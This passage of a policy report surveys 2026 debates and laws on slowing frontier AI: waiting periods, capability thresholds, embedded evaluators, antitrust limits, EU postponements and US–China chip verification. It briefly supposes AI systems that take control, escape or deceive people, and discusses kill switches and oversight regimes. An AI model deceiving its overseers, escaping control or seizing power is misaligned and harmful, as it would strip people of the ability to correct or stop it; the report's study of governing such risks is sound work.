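For Olle Häggström, who supports SURA, Anthropic's measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates what the 14-day wait would achieve. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. He also assumes that nothing else moves forward during each wait. The total delay is then

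6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. Häggström considers this generous, since six generations may be far too many and research would probably continue during the waits. If researchers used the previous model and worked at half speed, for example, each wait would cost only 7 days of progress and the total would be 42 days. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal minimum for the whole industry, Häggström's sum would come to between 360 and 540 days.

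The calculation measures only how far the waits postpone a disaster that Häggström thinks likely. It leaves out the chance that safety work during the waits would prevent the disaster. But two weeks is about as long as METR needs for one standard evaluation, so such short waits seem unlikely to make much difference on their own. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a small first step.

### Whether the fallback is a race by another name

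In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback. He says it recommends much the same thing as the openly nationalist argument that America must win the AI race. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it first. Buterin tests plans by asking whether the world would be better if everyone acted on them. The fallback does badly on this test because every developer can believe that it is the careful one. If they all accelerate for that reason, the race speeds up and nobody gains a lead.

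Alexander replied that he had always preferred a bargain with everyone, with a pause among the most careful companies as his second choice, and he accepted that those companies might fail to agree. But he does not think people who fail to reach a bargain should make their own side surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

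*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and answers it with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a citizens' militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, an AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device because a less responsible company is building one.

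Alexander's and Pace's comparisons differ in what happens when the better side wins. Ukraine's victory would not destroy Ukraine, but a doomsday device is just as deadly when a careful company owns it. If a careful company's superintelligence would lead to disaster 20% of the time and a careless company's 60% of the time, it matters a great deal who is first, and Alexander's comparisons fit fairly well. If the figures are 90% and 95%, Pace's fit better.

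### How much safety a lead can buy

The fallback also requires a long enough lead. Diario TI reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are usually a few months apart from each other and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every leading American developer joined the pause, they would have at most about a year. If one refused, the others would have only their lead over that company, perhaps two or three months. Habryka finds it extremely wild to expect anyone to solve the alignment problem even with a 6 to 12 month lead.

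Racing to extend the lead may not add any time for safety work. Suppose a careless rival will release a dangerous system in month 24. If the careful companies do not hurry, they will have their own in month 21 and can study it for 3 months. If they race, they will have it in month 15 and can study it for 9 months. The total time before the rival's release is the same, but researchers spend more of it with the dangerous system. That helps only if they learn more from that system than they would from weaker models.

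If the race also speeds up the careless rival, which copies published methods or attracts more investment, the rival might be ready in month 20. The careful companies would still have 5 months with the real system, 2 more than if they had not hurried, but the world would have 4 fewer months before the rival is ready. Alexander's plan is attractive if the last months with the real system are worth much more than earlier ones and followers gain little from the leader's speed. Nobody in the dispute has good figures for either.

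Theft could wipe out a developer's lead. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's worry that if a developer builds such a system and holds it back, somebody may steal the system or the methods for building it, because developers' security is too weak. If the chance of theft were 10% a month, for instance, a developer with a nine-month lead would have only a 39% chance of keeping the system to itself throughout.

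Christiano would instead pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. The fallback also needs strong security, so people on both sides have a reason to support an early pause that improves security. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly a small example of such a pause, since the company is using the time to protect its models from theft.

### What the two sides would have to agree on

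Mowshowitz supports stopping, but he thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they appear. He agrees with Alexander that people should work for a global pause while preparing for its failure, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that SURA would destroy the fallback if everyone followed it completely, but that is unlikely. He expects a few more resignations or a moderate campaign for stopping would help the global pause and might even help the fallback. He rejects the argument that building something deadly is acceptable because somebody else would build it anyway.

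Much of the disagreement is about how likely the world is to avoid disaster without a global pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause would certainly prevent disaster and has a 10% chance of happening if the careful companies continue. An optimist thinks that without a pause, the world has a 75% chance of avoiding disaster if the careful companies continue and a 60% chance if they stop. For the optimist, stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause to at least 44%. A pessimist puts the two chances of avoiding disaster at 20% and 10%, and would find stopping worthwhile if it raised the chance of a pause to 20%.

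Mowshowitz is unsure. He thinks current methods might be good enough to let AI systems take over alignment research, but that developers working at their present standard would very likely fail to carry out such a plan.

Häggström treats stopping as a duty, so no calculation of this kind would change his mind. He argues that if you are on course to destroy the world, you should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever your competitors do. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a halt is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

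Some evidence supports the other half of SURA, raising awareness. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Nate Soares, who campaigns for a halt, had planned a meeting with one member of Congress, and about six came with urgent questions.

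The Hugging Face attack had become public less than two months earlier, so the resignation can't explain the whole reaction. The reaction is also better evidence about employees who leave than about companies that stop. A company's halt would probably attract more attention than one resignation, but the company would also give up much more. And attention is still far from a global pause. Even after the jump, AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues in Shor's poll, about level with crime.

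## Pacing the whole industry: the 2026 proposals and laws

A developer that pauses alone has to worry about every rival. An industry-wide rule would remove much of that worry within one country, and in 2026 employees and executives of the leading companies began asking for such a rule.

### A request for the means to slow down

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI carries out. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

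The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", which they said the world lacks the tools to use, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to the government because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In their personal comments, signatories disagreed about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race that no single actor is willing to leave, and that people must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta called for responsibility and thoughtfulness but didn't mention slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the statement was very important but that he wouldn't use the word "deceleration", according to Mowshowitz's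 *AI #179 Part 2*.

Gao overstated the point, since OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training within weeks. But the pauses were short, which fits the statement's milder claim about pressure.

The race example with invented payoffs shows what a national law could add. In that example, the leader waits for further checks only if its chance of losing first place is at most 10%. Suppose domestic rivals have a 12% chance of overtaking it during the wait and foreign rivals have an independent 5% chance. The combined risk is about 16%, so the leader releases at once. If a law forces every domestic rival to wait too, only the 5% risk remains, and the leader is better off waiting. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that requires something it would not do alone. Because most frontier developers outside China are American, a US law would also achieve most of what an agreement among democracies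 could.

### Four mechanisms and the time they could add

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers would have had little to study. He now believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

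His November essay outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. It would require them to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally. The other four parts relate more directly to time.

| Mechanism | Time it could add | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None before release, but evaluators could start weeks or months earlier | For now, contracts with the companies; later, a law |
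| Mandatory testing | The length of the tests, probably weeks; no fixed limit if regulators block the model | Regulators, using government or licensed testers |
| Waiting period | At most 2 to 3 months per generation, unless an agency extends it | A law, with a qualified agency deciding on extensions |
| Capability thresholds | As long as safety lags behind capability | A qualified agency that sets the thresholds |

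Evaluators can gain time without delaying a release by starting during training. A tester who receives a model a week before release has 7 days, while one who follows the last three months of training has about 13 weeks. Some tests still need the finished model. Amodei argues for outside evaluators on the grounds that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers this his most important concession. Embedded evaluators could also verify compliance, since they would see whether a company kept a promise to wait.

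In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (HotAir, 2026), a hostile commentary that describes the November version in detail, lists a power to block training and internal use as well, subject to a defined administrative process. This added power matters when the danger begins before a model is released.

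The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has set for itself. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. As he describes it, the rule restricts research, not sales, so the company could presumably sell the model during the wait.

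How much the wait slows development depends on how useful the new model is. If researchers work at speed a with the old model and at speed b with the new one, a wait of w days sets them back by

w(1 − a/b) days of work at the new speed.

If developers must wait 90 days to use a model that would double their speed, they lose 45 days. If the model would make them only a tenth faster, they lose about 8 days. Over the six generations Häggström assumed in his calculation, they lose nine months in the first case and seven weeks in the second. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is the situation Amodei wants to control.

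Capability thresholds could add the most time. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers them to a cap on computing power. An agency would block the training or deployment of a model that passes a threshold unless the developer's safety measures have improved to match. If a developer reaches a threshold in March and needs ten months to meet the safety requirement, the agency would block the model until January. In principle, the block would last for the delay D needed to close the gap, however long that is. But Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, and an agency would need measures of both capability and safety.

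OpenAI has suggested a measure of capability. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Researchers give the model a text and record the probability p that it assigned to each word that actually came next. Over n words,

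perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/n</sup>.

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits two weaknesses in using perplexity to set a threshold. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold. Safety is even harder to measure, because nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely a model is to avoid a particular harmful behaviour. If evaluators cannot judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, the agency has to hold the model back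 indefinitely or accept weaker evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluation is the only one of the four mechanisms that has made much progress. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, so it started a month before Amodei publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators. This work produced METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. The public cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

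Anthropic also works with the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce date only from November. Both companies' evaluators are there by invitation.

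Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors work alongside a large bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that such supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

Even supervisors with legal powers can be too slow. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Likewise, an evaluator inside an AI company could find a fault and the release could still go ahead.

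The evaluators' independence is another difficulty. The American Conservative points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. These ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has published unwelcome ones. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access or payment has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Banks also pay fees that fund much of their own supervision, but the government chooses the supervisors. Amodei's proposed law could similarly let an agency assign the evaluators.

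### What competitors may agree on

OpenAI would leave more to the companies. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. They argue that common standards would let a developer be careful without losing ground to rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had lost ground to rivals during its September pause. But its proposal doesn't name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty, and it could also be illegal.

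Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices, divide customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models for three months, or to cap what their models can do, would look a lot like a limit on output or quality.

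Safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the harm. AI developers defending an agreement to slow down would be making nearly the same argument. The government has also brought an antitrust case over the pace of technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

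Companies can do a good deal without government protection from antitrust law. Each may decide on its own to pause, even if it hopes others will follow. They may lobby together for a law, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. They can usually share safety findings, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards, as long as they don't also exchange prices or release dates. Joint safety research and open technical standards are usually lawful too, if each company can still decide when to release its models.

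Anthropic's November delay raises no antitrust problem. Its June offer to slow down if every rival did the same is riskier because it resembles an invitation to agree. A standard that requires evidence of safety before release carries an antitrust risk somewhere between the two. It is easier to defend if an independent body writes it and companies can meet it at their own speed, and harder if competitors negotiate the date on which anyone may move ahead.

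In September, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks. They have a point, since much useful cooperation is already lawful. But a binding promise to wait, which would add the most time, does need legal protection. An informal assurance from the Justice Department might not be enough, because customers and rivals could still sue for three times their losses.

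### Laws, bills and a voluntary accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises.

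Congress had several stronger measures before it, though none was close to becoming law when the accord was signed.

| Measure | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports, independent reviews | Commerce secretary, in case of "imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee in mid-September |
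| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut a system down | Shutdown on request or in a crisis | Introduced on 23 July |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | The ban itself | Announced on 3 September, not yet introduced in mid-September |
| California and New York laws | Published safety plans, incident reports | Chiefly fines for breaking the rules | California's in force; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

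The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the federal bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and its duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a 269-page draft from June, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes. Under that draft, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to undergo an outside audit every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk.

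Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Obernolte called the process frustratingly slow. Amodei made a similar complaint in June, warning that Congress can take several years to act and that AI could be transformed in that time. If evaluators need extra time in 2027, a law that passes in 2029 will be too late to provide it.

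The bill would also let the government stop a model only at a late stage. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". If evaluators spent four weeks with a model and still could not tell whether it was safe, they would not have found an imminent catastrophe, so the government would have no ground to intervene. Amodei's threshold rule would hold the same model until the developer improved its safeguards. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers but wants the government to have tools for closing known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

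A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets an even higher bar. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Under both bills the government has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a threshold rule makes the developer show that its safeguards have kept up.

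The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI systems to be able to shut them down. Mowshowitz supports it but notes that the maximum fine is about $20 million a day. OpenAI's reported annual revenue of about $70 billion comes to $192 million a day, so a company of that size could keep its model running and pay the fine with about a tenth of its revenue. Mowshowitz thinks court orders would matter more.

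State laws mainly require disclosure, which helps outsiders judge a developer's claims but does not make anyone wait. A federal law could also weaken these state laws. Saxena reports that the wider House package would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the FRONTIER Act in full, understood that it would displace state rules permanently and leave nobody to enforce safety rules if the responsible federal official chose not to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar provision, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, from a budget bill. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor that states could exceed in most areas.

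### Europe postponed the duties and kept the products

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but ran out of time to put parts of it into effect on schedule. The Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, test for accuracy and document their work. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The duties for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover were due to start a year later.

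On 27 July, six days before the first deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months after the original ones. Companies can keep selling the systems in the meantime. The AI Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, so some products sold during the extra months may never have to meet the requirements.

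The postponement was partly for a technical reason. Suppliers can show compliance most easily by following European standards, which the standards bodies had not finished writing. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with the dates that became law as final deadlines. This limit is contingent, and more time should remove it.

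The unready standards explain why companies could not yet follow them, but lawmakers delayed the duties rather than the products partly because of competitiveness. The Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a campaign to reduce the burden on European business, and its proposal also extended reliefs for small companies to somewhat larger ones, which has nothing to do with missing standards. A ban on selling existing hiring software until the standards were ready would also have hurt employers who depend on it, so international rivalry was not the only reason to keep products on sale.

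The Omnibus also added some protections, including a ban from December 2026 on AI that generates intimate images of people. High-risk systems are mostly ordinary commercial software, not frontier models, whose makers have had separate duties since August 2025. The case is still a warning for Amodei's thresholds, because if the methods for checking aren't ready in time, a government may extend the deadline for companies and let their products stay in use.

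### Who gains from a slower frontier

Many critics think that pacing would mainly protect today's leading AI companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic is raising its rivals' costs, because a burden Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who says that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

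The cost argument has some force. If testing and evaluators cost $100 million a year, that is 10% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.5% of a $20 billion one. Amodei's law would exempt start-ups well below the frontier, so companies would take on this cost just as they became serious competitors.

The waiting period could have the opposite effect and hurt incumbents. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, the leader would have to wait while a follower that was catching up would not. A leader three months ahead could lose most of its advantage in a single 90-day wait, which would also leave it less time before a competitor caught up.

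Trump and the cartel critics make opposite claims about what the rules would do to Anthropic's profits. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

Others suspect that the warnings are aimed at investors. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and that the second essay followed eleven days later. It also lists earlier warnings that came close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them to coincide. Karpf's longer essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* accepts that Amodei may be sincere but stresses that his company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, long before the listing, which counts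 against the idea that he invented the cause for investors.

Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence about its motives than the timing is. Amodei publicly asked for regulators who could block training and for states to be free to go further, but the company's private draft gave the government a much narrower power and would override some state laws. After the text leaked in October, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI maintains that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever the essays recommend. Amodei's November outline has no bill text or sponsor, so lawmakers who want to act on it will have to write the stronger version themselves.

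Other critics think the plan slows AI far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts think the plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances, and quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders define superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Courts would have to decide which human to compare a system with, and on which tasks. A permanent ban would also outlaw a system that evaluators had shown to be safe, which Amodei's thresholds would allow.

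Amodei rejects a halt but wants an extra year or two. Even a 90-day wait would add only nine months over six generations if each new model doubles the speed of research. Most of the remaining time would have to come from the thresholds, and he has not proposed values for them.

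## Whether the United States and China could agree to a delay and check it

An American law can make all American developers wait, but not Chinese ones, so a domestic slowdown can last only as long as the United States' lead over its nearest foreign rival. A longer delay needs an agreement with China, and neither government would rely on the other's word.

### How far ahead the United States is

Some estimates give the American lead over China in months, and others compare test scores on a given day. Epoch AI uses an index of many benchmarks to estimate how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. It also estimates the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which are available only through the developer. Bloomberg Intelligence compares the best scores on a benchmark called LiveBench, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI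 over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Caixin Global (2026) reports a similar comparison from Stanford University's AI Index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several more estimates.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
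| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| Open-weight models and the frontier, Mozilla | September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models if recent restrictions bite, Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Best Chinese and American models, Stanford | April 2026 | 2.7% |
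| Best Chinese and American models, LiveBench | October 2026 | 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year |
| Best Chinese and American models, Artificial Analysis | Late November 2026 | 28% (47 points against 65) |

The rise from 3% to 28% in two months overstates how much the gap grew, because the first figure comes from LiveBench and the second from Artificial Analysis, which uses different tests. Artificial Analysis had just added some on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Anthropic had also released a stronger model in the meantime. A small gap between two high scores can also be misleading. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

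Estimates of the lag in months can also disagree. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, so the 8-point gap between open and closed models should equal about 7 months of progress. Yet Epoch AI puts the lag at 4 months. Either the frontier moved faster than its long-term trend in 2026, or the two methods measure the lag differently.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones depend on the method of counting, because scores jump when developers release new models. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 156 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind if analysts compare it with the January model and 5 months behind if they compare it with the July one. If they draw a straight line between the two American models, it is about 7 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01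 prefers fitting smooth lines to the data.

Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, so during that time its lead was longer than its public models suggested. Chinese developers may hold models back as well.

In the illustration from the first section, verification needed 18 months and researchers had a 3-month head start, which left a gap of 15 months. If every American developer waits and the United States is 7 months ahead, its rivals still have to agree to 8 months of delay. Epoch AI's range for the lead is 4 to 14 months, so the delay required of rivals could be anywhere from 11 months to 1.

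For misuse, the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best models may matter more. If American companies hold back a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, an equally capable open-weight model might be available in about four months, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an agreement with China would have to cover their release as well as their training.

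### Whether a country would spend its lead

Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and wants to keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that American policy implies larger is always better. She argues that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Americans treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, or China's strength in another field as proof that it is catching up at the frontier, so no measured lead feels safe.

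If she is right, the part of the lead that a government could use for a delay is much shorter than the measured lead. A government that always wants to be 7 months ahead has no room to delay when it is 7 months ahead. If export controls then stretch the lead to 9 months, it can delay for 2 months, unless it decides that it now wants to be 9 months ahead.

On the other hand, an American slowdown could also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. They are widely believed to use these models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, though several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it. If half of China's progress came from American models, and that half stopped when those models stopped improving, China would take 14 months to close a 7-month American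 lead. But Anthropic and other American companies are already making distillation harder, and the better they succeed, the less an American slowdown would hold China back in this way.

### Checking a delay without judging safety

A promise to wait is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, because inspectors only have to find out whether anyone is training a model beyond an agreed size, not whether a model has a hidden objective. A promise to wait until a model is safe would again require judging its safety, and the two governments would have to agree on what counts as safe.

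Even the easier task is harder than counting weapons. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a slowdown and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, the same chips and data centres can serve ordinary customers or train a frontier model, as EM360Tech points out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Inspectors can count chips, though, and most proposals start with that.

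The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require supervision of those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones at anything near the present scale. The delay would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, so ending it would still require safety verification.

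The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for training AI. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take about five years to reach the cap. But a cheater who combined a hundred such clusters could reach it in about 18 days, so inspectors also have to watch for small clusters working together.

### How inspectors would find a hidden training run

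The first step is a register of chips. Manufacturers report what they have sold, owners declare where the chips are, and inspectors visit to check that the two match. Satellite images and electricity records help find large sites that nobody declared. A register can reveal a missing shipment or a secret data centre, but not what a declared chip is computing. It also misses chips whose sale nobody recorded.

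Much of this needs no new technology, and the United States has begun a version of it without China's consent. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when an overseas data centre gives a Chinese-owned company access to a large amount of American computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies already providing more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February. American recipients in five countries with a high risk of smuggling must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI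 Chips* (2026). Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

The American threshold would be too high for MIRI's treaty, because 750 H100s could reach the draft's training cap in about 39 days. A government can demand such records quickly, as the rule shows, but checking their accuracy will take longer.

The next step is to check what registered chips are doing, and Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a short fingerprint of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and rerun short stretches of the declared training to see whether it produces the same fingerprints. A fingerprint that matches no declared run suggests hidden training. If a developer used 1% of its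 chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

This method does not cover chips missing from the register. A developer could also disguise some training as ordinary use. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers from the outside. Rerunning a company's training also exposes trade secrets unless both sides trust the computers the inspectors use.

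A chip with a secret key could instead sign a statement of what it had computed, and inspectors could check the signature remotely. But most existing chips lack the necessary features. Suppose engineers need two years to design new ones, and the world's stock of AI chips then doubles every year. Even if every new chip had the features, the new chips would make up half of the stock three years after design began and three quarters after four. Attaching separate monitoring devices to existing chips could shorten the wait.

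Each side would also suspect the other's hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. China is unlikely to accept an American chip's record of its activity unless Chinese engineers can examine the design, and the United States would probably require the same of Chinese chips.

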